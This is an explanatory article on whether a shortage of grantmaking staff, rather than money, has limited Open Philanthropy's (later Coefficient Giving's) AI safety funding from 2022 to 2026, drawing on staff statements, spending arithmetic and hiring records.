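# Grantmaker capacity as the stated limit on AI safety philanthropy since 2022

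## How Open Philanthropy makes AI grants and what a staff limit would mean

Open Philanthropy is an American philanthropic funder and adviser. It is the largest funder of AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, a change that Coefficient Giving (2025) linked to its aim of working with more donors.

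Since 2023, Open Philanthropy's leaders have said repeatedly that a shortage of staff, not money, holds back their AI grants. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a Coefficient Giving recruitment notice from spring 2026, says "our biggest constraint is people, not funding". These people are grantmakers, who find, investigate and recommend grants. Grantmaker capacity is how much of that work they can do in a given period. If the leaders are right, good projects are going without money that the donors would gladly give.

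According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an account of a conversation with Tuna, Good Ventures has no staff of its own and relies on Coefficient Giving to find things worth funding. When Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, it said that Tuna and Moskovitz funded most of its grants and paid its operating costs. Because the couple pays for staff as well as grants, a lack of money for salaries is an unlikely reason for a small team.

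The AI teams belong to the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) division, called "longtermism" until 2023. One team funds technical research on making AI systems safe. Another, AI Governance and Policy, funds work on the laws, norms and institutions around the most capable systems. Luke Muehlhauser leads it, and it directed over $140 million in 2025. A capacity-building team pays to train people and grow the field; "capacity" in its name refers to the field, not to grantmakers. Short Timelines Special Projects, a later addition led by Claire Zabel, takes on work that would matter most if transformative AI arrives soon. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The division also includes a biosecurity team, so division-wide totals overstate AI funding.

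### From first contact to renewal

Most grants begin when an investigator talks with a person or organisation that might merit funding, learns roughly what they want to do, and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* calls this stage Strong Interest. It lets senior staff stop a weak case before anyone has worked on it for weeks. Some teams use the stage only for large or complex grants. Others skip it when an applicant has already sent a full proposal through an open call, or when a renewal is not much larger than the previous grant.

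In the full investigation that follows, the investigator asks what the applicant would do and why it would matter, what might go wrong, and how they would use grants of different sizes. A typical case takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time; complex or multi-year cases usually take four to six months. Coefficient Giving's guide states the applicant's hours but not the investigator's, which are the hours that matter for a staff limit.

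80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) describes investigators using a mix of rules of thumb, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants. They seldom rely on a calculation. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Investigators spend much of their effort judging people, and because applicants have reason to overstate their record, they also talk to former colleagues and neutral experts. Trevor Levin, a programme officer on the governance team, tries to shorten investigations by asking early which piece of evidence would most likely change his mind. If a proposal looks weak but lies outside his knowledge, a fifteen-minute call with the right expert may settle it, he says in Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026).

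An investigator who wants to go ahead writes a longer case for their manager and the senior leadership, who usually decide within one or two weeks. Some senior staff also control a small discretionary pool and can recommend grants from it without this step. After approval, a separate grants team works out the legal structure, checks the recipient and tracks the payments. Open Philanthropy's *Day in the Life* of a grants team member describes this work. The team sends a formal recommendation to Good Ventures or another legal payer, and over 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approve are paid. In 2024, the median wait for payment ranged from 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits to 76 days for universities abroad. Hiring more grantmakers would do little to shorten that wait.

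Grants keep taking staff time after they are paid. Investigators commonly check in with grantees every six months, and renewing a grant requires a new investigation, though sometimes a faster one. When the farm animal team declines to renew a grant, it often still gives the grantee a year's funding, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*. Each grant made this year will therefore take more staff time a year or two later, and a team that expands its portfolio without adding staff has less and less time for new grantees.

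### Passive and active grantmaking

Grantmakers commonly distinguish passive grantmaking, in which staff judge the proposals that arrive, from active grantmaking, in which they decide what ought to exist and recruit people to build it. Julian Hazell (2026) describes both in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, drawing on two and a half years on the governance team. In passive work, a grantmaker can accept or reject a proposal, but may also ask for a different budget, make the second half of the money conditional on milestones, or push the applicant to attempt something bigger. Active work might mean drafting the plan for a new organisation and pitching it to possible founders, or writing a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that describes the work a funder wants.

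Muehlhauser divides his team's grants a little differently in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026. Some come from proposals, some are renewals, and some go to new organisations that his staff set out to create. He writes that the last kind takes far more staff time per dollar than the other two, though he gives no figure. He says his team has moved toward these grants because it still sees gaps that no good applicant has offered to fill.

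The time a grant takes varies a good deal. Chris Bakerlee of the biosecurity team asked a contact whether they had met anyone interesting at an event, heard about a master's graduate in Europe, and recommended several months of support after one conversation and a couple of reference checks. This active grantmaking was quick, but the grant was small. He took almost two months over an unsolicited proposal for a fellowship on AI and biology.

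Staff accounts of their own time suggest that grantmakers spend well under a full working week on investigation itself. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his hours on advice to grantees, strategy memos, hiring and training, and relations with other funders. Abbey Chaver, who works on AI security, splits her time about equally between meetings, research, and writing up grants or memos. Bakerlee may have 6 to 12 investigations open at once. On the Tuesday that Levin describes, he spent an hour on a call with an applicant for a large grant, two hours finishing a write-up, and much of the rest of the day on email, a call with a grantee and a talk with an outside funder. These accounts are recollections, mostly from recruitment material, and none is based on a timesheet.

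### When a limit binds

Every funder is short of several things, so one can truthfully say it needs more staff even when staff isn't what limits its spending. A limit is binding if loosening it would increase spending on grants above the funder's cost-effectiveness bar, while loosening the others would not. That bar is the minimum expected good per dollar a grant must offer to be funded.

Suppose a funder has a budget of $80 million and staff who can investigate $50 million of projects a year, in a field with $120 million of projects above its funding bar. It spends $50 million. More donations or more excellent applicants would not raise that figure, but more grantmakers would. Once the staff can investigate $80 million of projects, the budget becomes the limit and further hires don't increase spending. The limit can therefore change from year to year. Money was a plausible limit in 2022,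 when the FTX Future Fund, another large funder of the same causes, collapsed and Good Ventures' assets fell.

The limit may instead be a shortage of fundable projects. EA Funds, a smaller funder, is launching a Transformative AI Fund on the bet that a great deal of money will soon arrive in a field with too few organisations to use it. Founders may also be scarce, since an idea cannot take a grant without someone to run it. By September 2026 Coefficient Giving was advertising for founders through *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. Another possible limit is strategy. Hazell reports that even after a decade of grantmaking, hardly anyone on the team had looked into some important areas, and that a week's shallow study could turn up good opportunities.

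The need for donors' consent could also limit grants. The 99.5% payment rate doesn't rule this out, because it covers only cases that staff chose to bring forward, and staff have little reason to investigate what they know the donors will refuse. 80,000 Hours says that Good Ventures stopped funding some causes within Open Philanthropy's remit. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, later wrote in a forum comment that Good Ventures had become open to recommendations in at least one such area, digital minds, which concerns whether AI systems can have interests that count morally. Hazell says that the donors' preferences seldom troubled him, but that he knows others who had much bigger problems with them.

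A reader of Muehlhauser's post named five AI safety organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use, and asked why a funder with money to spare needed more staff to pay them. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation may still have a funding gap. It may want a wider mix of donors. Its extra plans may do some good but fall below the bar for funding. It may have grown since its last grant, and his team cannot re-examine every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue. Only the last two reasons are staff limits, and he did not say how often each applies, so his reply does not show how much of the gap more staff would close.

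A staff shortage could be a shortage of investigators or of the managers and senior leaders who approve grants. Hiring an investigator adds time for investigations, but each case still needs attention from a manager and senior leadership. Muehlhauser says that his team can take on only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers. If approvers' time is the limit, hiring junior staff will lengthen the queue for approval and leave spending about the same.

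The argument predates the AI boom. Much of AI safety funding grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In the late 2010s, the movement debated whether it lacked money or talent. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on …* discusses surveys from 2017 and 2018 in which the median leader would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet the same organisations hired slowly and sometimes turned away people who looked qualified. In March 2019 an anonymous post, *EA is vetting-constrained*, argued instead that the movement had money, capable people and at least 10 to 20 young organisations that could use both, but too few grantmakers to vet those organisations. Agarwalla (2020), in *Collection of constraints in EA*, credits the post to Toon Alfrink.

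Grantmakers who replied agreed only in part. Denise Melchin of the EA Meta Fund said she had received fewer applications than she expected and had time to spare, but that her area lacked mentoring and active outreach. Zabel, who was already at Open Philanthropy, thought vetting was close to the problem but not exactly it. She wrote that the easy grants had already been made, and that each further one took more effort to find, vet, advise or refocus.

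### The arithmetic of spending

Zabel's reply was about hours per grant, one of four quantities that together fix what a funder spends:

spending = grantmakers × (investigating hours each ÷ hours per grant) × dollars per grant

The term in brackets is the number of grants that one grantmaker completes in a year. As an invented example, suppose a team has 10 grantmakers who each have 1,000 hours a year to investigate grants. That is roughly what remains of a 1,500-hour working year after subtracting the third that Hazell gives for other duties. If a grant takes 100 hours and averages $0.5 million, the team makes 100 grants a year and spends $50 million. The team could double its spending in several ways.

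| Change | Grantmakers | Hours per grant | Dollars per grant | Grants | Spending | Dollars per grantmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | $0.5 million | 100 | $50 million | $5 million |
| Double the staff | 20 | 100 | $0.5 million | 200 | $100 million | $5 million |
| Halve the hours per grant | 10 | 50 | $0.5 million | 200 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Double the grant size | 10 | 100 | $1 million | 100 | $100 million | $10 million |

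Two of the three require no hiring. A funder can halve the hours by simplifying its approval rules or trusting applicants more, and it can double the grant size by telling grantees it already knows to ask for more. The formula measures only dollars, not how well they are spent. A funder that hurries its investigations may approve grants below its bar, and a grantee may achieve less with its second million than with its first.

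It also explains how a team can work harder and spend less. Suppose the original ten people put half their hours into active grants that take 400 hours each. They now make 50 passive grants and about 12 active ones, and if the grants stay the same size, spending falls from $50 million to about $31 million. The team would be right to complain that it is short of hours. But those hours are going into the search for founders who never applied, so a supply of good founders would relieve the team as surely as new colleagues would. This makes a shortage of staff hard to distinguish from a shortage of founders in active grantmaking.

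The formula is true by definition, so it can divide growth in spending among its terms but cannot explain that growth. If spending quadruples while the staff doubles, the product of the other terms must also double. Those terms do vary. Coefficient Giving wrote in its 2026 notice that grantmakers in the GCR division move an average of more than $10 million a year each, and that many move more than $50 million in their first year. The terms can also change together, since a funder that comes to expect transformative AI sooner may for that reason hire, enlarge its grants and speed up its investigations in the same year.

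## What the organisation's leaders and staff said, 2022 to 2026

At the start of 2022, Open Philanthropy's leaders planned to roughly double their grants that year and said they would have to hire to keep pace. In the spring of 2023, Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that "the size and number of opportunities for productive grantmaking" had mostly held back longtermist spending. He still did not describe a shortage of grantmakers. He thought the fields had since matured enough to absorb more spending.

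Money was the newer concern, because the organisation's available assets had lost almost half their value over 2022. Increasing the AI safety budget now reduced the global health budget more directly than before. The leadership also paused new commitments in the GCR division until early 2023. During the pause, more grantmakers might have found more projects, but they could not have committed money to them.

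### 2023: too few people to assess proposals

Within months the explanation had changed to a shortage of staff. In 2023 people in the field were saying that money for AI safety had become very tight. Ajeya Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, replied on a forum that the organisation wanted to spend more, but that all its AI teams were understaffed and could not assess every plausible proposal. She was the only person there who worked mainly on grants for technical research, and she had held off a public call for applications because she could not have kept up with them.

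Cotra said that seed money for new research organisations, especially those with young founders, often led to complications that grants to academics and career-changers did not. Open Philanthropy therefore asked more of someone who wanted to start an organisation than of the same person applying for PhD funding. Cotra was also very unsure how to think about grants to new organisations. Senior staff had not had time to settle a policy, so they had to think through each case afresh, which took up more of their already scarce time. A founder she turned away in 2023 might have been rejected because staff lacked time or because she was unconvinced, and by her account each problem made the other worse.

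By October Cotra was recruiting, and in *New roles on my team* (2023) she described all the GCR teams as "heavily capacity constrained right now" and thought her own was the most constrained. A properly staffed team, she wrote, would know the most promising 5 to 30 percent of the people and groups in its field and hear about most of the plausible newcomers. It would consider a large share of them carefully enough to reach a deliberate decision, and later check what the big grants had produced. Her team fell far short of this and had not even found time to get to know academics who might move into safety research. She thought technical giving could easily double or more if the team had more capacity.

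Cotra gave the most specific account in 2023 of the work that went undone, but she also gave reasons to doubt that more staff would be enough. The programme had changed leaders and direction several times. She did not yet know which kinds of technical research she most wanted to see, or how to tell whether a technique was promising, and the answers could change what she pitched to researchers. A new colleague could help with those questions, but not just by reading more applications.

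She added in a footnote that technical giving in 2022 and 2023 was considerably larger than in the several years before, although fewer staff were working on it. If staffing had been the only limit, spending should have fallen when staff left. Some of the money went to researchers left without funding when the FTX Future Fund collapsed, so an unusually large number of applicants may explain part of the rise.

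Open Philanthropy staff held an online "ask me anything" session, *AMA* (2023), in October as part of the same recruitment drive. Someone asked why a funder with such a long history in the field had so few people making its AI grants. Muehlhauser answered that for several years he had been unclear about the governance team's strategy and had not wanted to hire people for jobs that might disappear when it changed. He called this a mistake and wished he had started to grow the team by 2021 at the latest. Even after three recent hires, he wrote, they were all "turning down opportunities for lack of bandwidth constantly". He added that the first grantmakers on the technical side had left for other work, and that he had found it hard to interest technical people in making grants when they could do research.

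Eli Rose of the capacity-building team guessed, without much confidence, that the organisation had set its hiring bar somewhat too high. Teams unsure of their strategy look for people with a wide variety of skills, Rose said, which raises the bar. Muehlhauser and Rose described different hesitations, but both traced the staff shortage to uncertainty about what the staff would do. The organisation had therefore created part of the limit itself, though the limit could still have been real by 2023.

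### 2024 and early 2025: other causes alongside the shortage

Berger (2024) raised staffing in the annual review, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, writing that the expansion of GCR work in 2023 had been "more about staffing than funding". Grants had not risen much yet, he wrote, but a large hiring round would make room for more in later years. The supply of suitable projects also remained a limit. An internal process had concluded that extra money should lean toward catastrophic risks, provided staff could find projects that were cost-effective enough. After the FTX collapse, the leadership had also raised the GCR division's cost-effectiveness bar to avoid the rashness of the years when FTX money was plentiful, and a higher bar leaves fewer projects to fund, however many people are looking for them.

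In the same review, Berger wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views. He did not present this as a limit on spending, but it changed who had to agree to a grant while a shortage of grantmaking staff was becoming a common explanation for that limit.

In the forum comments on the review, a reader objected that a plan to roughly double GCR spending over a few years looked far too timid, given how soon many forecasters expected transformative AI. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that, at least for now, "the main reason is lack of staff capacity". The staff member said that the AI teams were putting great effort into hiring but still not finding as many qualified candidates as they wanted, and that anyone who wanted faster spending should encourage people to apply. The exchange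 also included the rejoinder that a funder can, in theory, give out more dollars per hour of staff time. The technical team tried something similar in 2025 when it changed how it approved grants.

Only Peter Favaloro, who was then building a new technical team, reported an attempt to find out what grants the organisation was missing because of the shortage. He was replying to Ozzie Gooen, who had complained on the forum that Open Philanthropy gave technical safety surprisingly little support. Favaloro agreed that too little grantmaking capacity had held back technical grants over the previous year or two, and said this was partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He added in brackets that when the team had tried to learn what it was missing, it had been "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found.

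That remark is evidence against the simplest explanation, that good proposals were piling up because nobody had time to read them. Capable researchers may instead not have written proposals yet, perhaps because the largest funder had no general call for technical work. If so, a lack of staff was still part of the problem, since running a call takes staff. Favaloro did not say how his team had searched or how many grants it had found. A project can also be fundable without being "excellent" and "shovel-ready", so there may have been a good number of fundable projects that he was not counting.

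A few months later, Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called the organisation's rate of technical spending "too slow" and said that it was now trying to catch up. He blamed this partly on the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people. An external search for someone with long technical experience had failed before Favaloro took over the portfolio. He also said that the leadership had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants and had not updated fast enough on how progress in AI was changing the value of such research. He added that Open Philanthropy had probably been too slow to hire dedicated staff for information security, which includes protecting the trained weights of AI models from theft. It had recognised early that this work was important, but for years nobody there had been clearly responsible for it.

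Disappointment with past grants is a separate cause from a shortage of staff, but it can lead to one, because a funder that expects little from technical research has little reason to hire people to find more of it. The tiny technical team of 2023 may have been a result of that low opinion as much as a cause of low spending. Berger did not say who had been disappointed or when, and Cotra, for one, had been eager to expand in 2023. Berger also did not say how much each cause had mattered, so his account supports the staff explanation but does not show that staffing was the larger cause.

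He was still writing about opportunities in March 2025, two years after he had named them as the historical limit. He wrote that whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI risk was an open question, and that the answer would depend largely on finding projects that could use the money quickly and well.

### 2026: too few people to create new grantees

By the spring of 2026, the complaint had shifted to how grantmakers should divide their time. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger described two competing uses of "scarce grantmaker time": helping existing grantees expand, and helping to create new organisations that may grow large. The second takes more work at first, but he thought it could bring better results later. Some teams would favour the first and others the second. AI giving might therefore not rise dramatically in 2026, and if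 he had to choose, he preferred growth in later years to immediate growth.

Staff time limited spending here partly because the leaders had chosen a slower way to use it. Berger defended the choice by saying that for many of the organisation's best grants, there was nothing to fund until staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the grantee themselves, and that these grants ended up far above the funding bar.

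He also wrote that funding and talent had been the main obstacles in technical safety research since early 2025, whereas earlier the field had lacked useful lines of research. Since the field's largest funder has money to give, its shortage of staff may be one cause of the field's shortage of funding. He added that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across all the organisation's focus areas. This seems to conflict with the recruitment notice of the same spring, which listed people ahead of funding as the biggest constraint, but the notice was about the GCR division, while his remark also covered global health and farm animals. Both can be true if some divisions are short of money and others are short of staff.

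Berger reported that some of the people he wanted to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at large AI companies, and thought such jobs about as useful as grantmaking. Coefficient Giving was considering higher pay but would not match the companies. There may be good reasons for that, but higher pay might reduce the shortage, and to that extent the size of the shortage was the funder's choice.

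The older complaint persisted. In March 2026, a few weeks after leaving the governance team, Hazell wrote that his colleagues had regularly rejected proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar, or left them waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly. They left ideas for new projects unexplored for the same reason. He could imagine money or ideas becoming the bottleneck one day but thought the field was far from that point. He also argued that more grantmakers would bring in more money, because donors give more readily when someone can find and vet good projects.

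Muehlhauser made the boldest claim in May, writing in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant that the millions this person would have granted "will just sit in an account for another year". He told a commenter that his team would probably spend most of its new working time on strategy and active grantmaking. He thought the field needed dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. His team had closed its call for proposals to make time for this work, though he would have preferred to do both.

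In a footnote he conceded that founders were a second bottleneck for new organisations. He answered that grantmakers can find more founders by searching longer, and that much of the team's success so far had come from people outside its usual circle. This is reasonable if the founders exist and will say yes, but readers cannot judge his claim about the idle millions without knowing how long it takes to find a founder. A new hire who assesses a waiting application can move money within months, while one who looks for someone to run an auditing firm moves money only if the search succeeds.

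This change in what staff meant by limited capacity affects what hiring could be expected to achieve. In 2023, Cotra and Muehlhauser mostly meant that the team could not assess the proposals that came in or would have come in. If that was the problem, more staff should soon have led to more grants. In 2026, Muehlhauser and Berger mostly meant that important organisations did not exist and that staff were needed to help create them, which can be true even when no applicants are waiting for a decision. The two meanings overlapped, since Cotra already wanted time in 2023 to steer researchers toward neglected problems, and Hazell still saw a queue shortly before he left. The shift also came partly from a decision about what staff should do, because closing a call for proposals reduces the number that arrive.

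Aaron Scher questioned this point in a comment under Muehlhauser's post. Scher sorted the possibilities by whether money and strong applicants were each plentiful or scarce, and thought the present case was closest to plentiful money and few strong applicants. To Scher, it was not obvious that a funder in that position should hire more grantmakers, since its existing ones might do better to leave and start the missing projects themselves. More grantmakers are worth having if active grantmaking works, but Scher had not seen evidence that settled whether it does. Muehlhauser had reported strong success, but his post did not include a record of attempts and failures that readers could use to check this.

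Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether grantmaker capacity was the limit. If about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and about 50 are full-time grantmakers, there are 28 workers for each grantmaker, which looked like a manageable number. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the count of workers was probably too low, and that the ratio left out people who could enter the field if someone funded them. The grantmaker also said that staff felt more constrained in evaluating or creating opportunities than in directing money to them. Abramovitch answered that this might only mean there was a lot of money available, and that some grantmakers should move into direct work. The two were partly addressing different questions, because a shortage of grantmakers can hold down spending even if a particular person would do more good in a laboratory or a think tank.

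Another commenter asked why the organisation did not investigate less thoroughly. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already asking for less rigour than a year earlier. Emily Oehlsen, who became Coefficient Giving's president and took over its AI work in 2025, described a similar change in September in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. She reported shorter investigations, fewer sign-offs, bigger grants and more encouragement to grantees to ask for larger sums, and gave shorter timelines as one reason for the urgency.

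She wrote that the organisation was still short of capacity and that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time". The changes let each grantmaker do much more but would not be enough on their own to keep up with the plans. She distinguished impact from spending and put impact first when the two conflicted. She expected to keep refusing even some good proposals to concentrate on the most important bets. She also wrote that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them, a shortage that would remain even if every grantmaking post were filled.

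Cotra had made the same complaint when she was the whole technical team, and Oehlsen made it when AI commitments were on course to pass $1 billion for the year. Both may well have been right, because the plans had grown along with the staff. But if the complaint was true both before and after such a large rise in spending, it isn't evidence of how much of the rise came from hiring.

### How far to trust the speakers

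All of them were seeking applicants, or at least thinking about hiring. Cotra's October post and Muehlhauser's of May 2026 were recruitment notices, and the annual letters invited readers to apply. People who are recruiting have an obvious reason to stress how much the next hire will matter. Muehlhauser wrote that a single application could really affect how many people his team could hire.

A staff shortage is also a comfortable explanation for a funder, because it is kinder than telling an applicant that the project was weak and it puts no blame on the donors. There is no sign that any of the speakers made the shortage up for these reasons. Team leaders know their own workload better than outsiders do, and the complaint came from several teams. But the speakers shared an employer and a view of the field, so ten repetitions of the claim are much weaker evidence than ten separate observations.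 Hazell had left the organisation and no longer had posts to fill there, but he had worked for Muehlhauser, was about to join another AI safety funder, and was writing to persuade people to become grantmakers.

The admissions of error deserve more weight, especially those the speaker had little to gain from making. Muehlhauser's regret that he did not hire by 2021 is candid, but expressing it also lets applicants know how badly the team needs them. Berger had less to gain from writing that his organisation had misjudged the value of technical research, since this does not help recruitment and offers an explanation for the low spending other than a shortage of grantmakers. Favaloro's surprise at finding so few ready grants is also valuable because it weakened the case he was making.

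Nobody gave a count of the proposals declined for lack of time. Muehlhauser said "constantly" and Hazell "regularly", and Cotra's guess that technical giving could double was about as close as anyone came in 2023 to estimating how much funding the shortage held back. A log of the proposals each team declined for this reason, with the sums requested, would make the claim much easier to check. It would not show how many deserved the money, since staff declined them without finding out.

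## Hiring records: team sizes, recruitment rounds and unfilled posts

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a yearly count of its AI grantmakers. Staff described their teams in enough detail to reconstruct the numbers up to October 2023, but only fragmentary information is available for later years.

### The technical team

Daniel Dewey led the technical programme at first, and Catherine Olsson had joined him by about 2019. Cotra recalled in *New roles on my team* that by 2020 or 2021 Nick Beckstead was running a team of three that included Dewey and Olsson, and that the team also had half of Asya Bergal's time. Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson left for other jobs in 2021.

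For a while nobody was in charge. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and then co-chief executive, handled the bigger grants, such as those to the research group Redwood Research. Bergal handled smaller ones, including a PhD fellowship and a request for proposals that Beckstead had started. Then Karnofsky moved to direct work on AI risk, and Bergal went full-time to the capacity-building team. Cotra, until then a researcher, began making grants in October 2022 and soon had to spend all her time on people and projects left without funding by the FTX collapse. A more normal technical programme, staffed by one person, resumed in late January 2023.

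Cotra recruited privately early that year and hired Max Nadeau, who started in October. The capacity-building team also funded some technical work, mostly training, so she was not the only source of technical grants. After the departures of 2021, nobody worked mainly on the programme, and two years later it had two people.

In 2024 Cotra turned to tracking AI capabilities. Late that year Favaloro, who had already been building a new team to supplement her grantmaking, took over her portfolio. He reported that he had hired some junior grantmakers, without saying how many, and would probably look for more after publishing an open call. Cotra left the organisation in 2025, as did Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, who had also worked on broad questions of AI strategy. Cotra had already handed over her grants, so the technical team lost little grantmaking time when she left.

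### The governance team

Muehlhauser has led governance grants since about 2019. He held off hiring while his strategy kept changing. He wrote in the *AMA* that by 2022 he had so much to do and so little time that he had to recruit despite the risk. Alex Lawsen, Trevor Levin and Julian Hazell joined through a couple of private recruitment rounds. Hazell started in August 2023 as a programme associate, a junior grade, according to Coefficient Giving's staff biography, *Julian Hazell*.

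In October 2023 Cotra put the governance team at five people and the capacity-building team at eight. Muehlhauser and his three recruits account for four of the five on governance. Cotra did not name the fifth, who may not have been a grantmaker. She and Nadeau, the only two who concentrated on technical research, brought the total for the three teams to 15. More than half of the 15 were on the capacity-building team, which funded training and the growth of the field. Some of the 15 also did other work, and the capacity-building team served biosecurity as well.

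The governance team has grown since, though nobody has said by how much. In May 2026 Muehlhauser listed Levin, Hazell, "Nick" and "Catherine" as people he had hired during or soon after their studies. At most one of the last two can have been the unnamed fifth member in 2023. Hazell left early in 2026. Later that year Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, joined as managing director of public policy. He oversees Coefficient Giving's work on American AI policy, but also its government relations and a fund for economic growth, so he adds less than one full-time person to AI grantmaking.

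| Date | Technical team | Governance team |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to about 2018 | Dewey leads; full count unknown | Unknown |
| About 2019 | Dewey and Olsson | Muehlhauser leads; others unknown |
| 2020 to 2021 | 3, plus half of Bergal's time | Muehlhauser leads; others unknown |
| After the departures of 2021 | Nobody in charge; Karnofsky and Bergal make grants | Muehlhauser leads; others unknown |
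| October 2022 to September 2023 | 1 (Cotra) | Growing through private rounds |
| October 2023 | 2 | 5 |
| Early 2025 | Favaloro and an unknown number of juniors | Unknown |
| End of 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

Figures for the whole organisation cannot fill these gaps, because it can grow quickly without adding any AI grantmakers. Berger reported that it grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024. In a staff article published by Coefficient Giving (2026), Dylan Matthews recalled that over a third of the staff worked in operations when he joined in December 2025. The team that works with outside donors grew from 2 people to 10 in 2025, and the communications team doubled in little more than a year.

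Other figures set rough upper limits on the number of AI grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world made AI safety grants, and Coefficient Giving employed only some of them. Coefficient Giving also said its grantmakers each made an average of more than $10 million in grants a year. It reported committing about $416 million to AI and biosecurity in 2025, which would mean about 40 grantmakers at most in the whole GCR division. But it did not say which year the average describes, and the $1 billion it expected to grant in 2026 would raise the limit to 100. The safest reading seems to be a few dozen AI grantmakers at most, and no public figures break that number down by team.

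### The rounds

The private searches of 2022 and 2023 brought in at least four grantmakers: Nadeau on the technical side, and Lawsen, Levin and Hazell in governance. Muehlhauser described the large public round that followed as a continuation of this hiring. He said the teams had combined their recruitment because many candidates might suit more than one team.

Open Philanthropy announced that round on 29 September 2023, with over 20 posts. A reader went through the careers page for the *AMA* and found 22 titles, seven of them on the two AI teams. The three governance posts were for a generalist, a specialist in American policy advocacy, and a specialist in technical tools for governance, such as security features on AI chips. Cotra first advertised one technical post and then added three more, including one for an executive assistant.

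By late October, about 50 people had applied to the technical team and about 100 to governance, though staff expected many more near the deadline. Open Philanthropy then moved the deadline from 9 to 27 November. It also warned that it might leave posts empty if no applicant met its standard.

Berger wrote in late March 2024 that the round was nearly over and that he expected 10 to 15 hires from it. If each of the 22 titles stood for one post, 7 to 12 posts would have gone unfilled. He did not break down the hires by team. Biosecurity alone had eight of the titles. If hires were proportional to titles, the AI teams would have gained three to five people, but that is only a guess.

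Berger worried that the new staff would be too junior. This was likely, because every grantmaking post on the AI teams was for a programme associate or senior programme associate, the grades below programme officer. Berger planned to put more effort into senior hiring and regretted nearly missing one good candidate, Howie Lempel. Lempel, an early employee who had been away for seven years, returned as interim head of the GCR division only because Muehlhauser had noticed that Lempel was considering a move.

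The technical team failed to find a senior outsider in its 2024 search and advertised again a year later. Open Philanthropy (2025) invited applications at every level of seniority, with a deadline of 24 November, and expected a successful applicant to direct tens of millions of dollars a year. It did not say how many people it wanted to hire, and no result seems to be public.

In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) opened a hiring round for ten or more grantmakers and senior generalists on five teams: governance, short timelines, capacity building, biosecurity and the GCR executive team. The round did not include the technical team, which had held its own in the autumn.

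The governance team wanted generalists, American policy grantmakers, a China specialist, an information security specialist and a chief of staff for Muehlhauser. In 2023 it had mentioned China and information security only as subjects a new hire might take up, but by 2026 each had its own post. The work may have outgrown what one generalist could cover, or earlier hiring rounds may not have brought in the expertise.

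The original deadline was 17 May. Muehlhauser announced in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it had been extended to 24 May because there were too few applications.

| Round | Posts | Hires |
|---|---|---|
| Private governance rounds, 2022 to 2023 | Unknown | At least 3 |
| Private technical search, 2023 | Unknown | 1 |
| Joint public round, autumn 2023 | Over 20, with 7 titles on the AI teams | 10 to 15 expected across all teams; final number unknown |
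| Senior technical search, 2024 | 1 | 0 |
| Junior technical hiring, by early 2025 | Unknown | Some; number unknown |
| Technical round, autumn 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Joint public round, spring 2026 | 10 or more on five teams | Unknown |

The number of posts and the number of hires are both known only for the failed search. The records for the 2023 round are nearly as complete, but Berger's figure was a forecast. Muehlhauser wrote in 2026 that his organisation routinely ends rounds with fewer hires than it planned. The incomplete figures are consistent with this, but they don't show whether the shortfall was usually one post or half of the posts.

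### Why posts stayed empty

A lack of applicants is not the main explanation. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team said in 2023 that, in rounds he had worked on, the team would often have hired nobody without the best one to three candidates. He had also seen rounds end without a hire. A colleague who had run about four rounds agreed that they would have led to far fewer hires, or none, without the top few applicants. In their experience, candidate quality dropped sharply after the first few, at least as Open Philanthropy measured it.

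When a reader asked in 2026 why the organisation did not make an offer to the runner-up, Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes does, but that it does not hire below its standard, partly because managers have little time. He added that staff judge candidates on limited evidence, so they may have rejected some people who were good enough.

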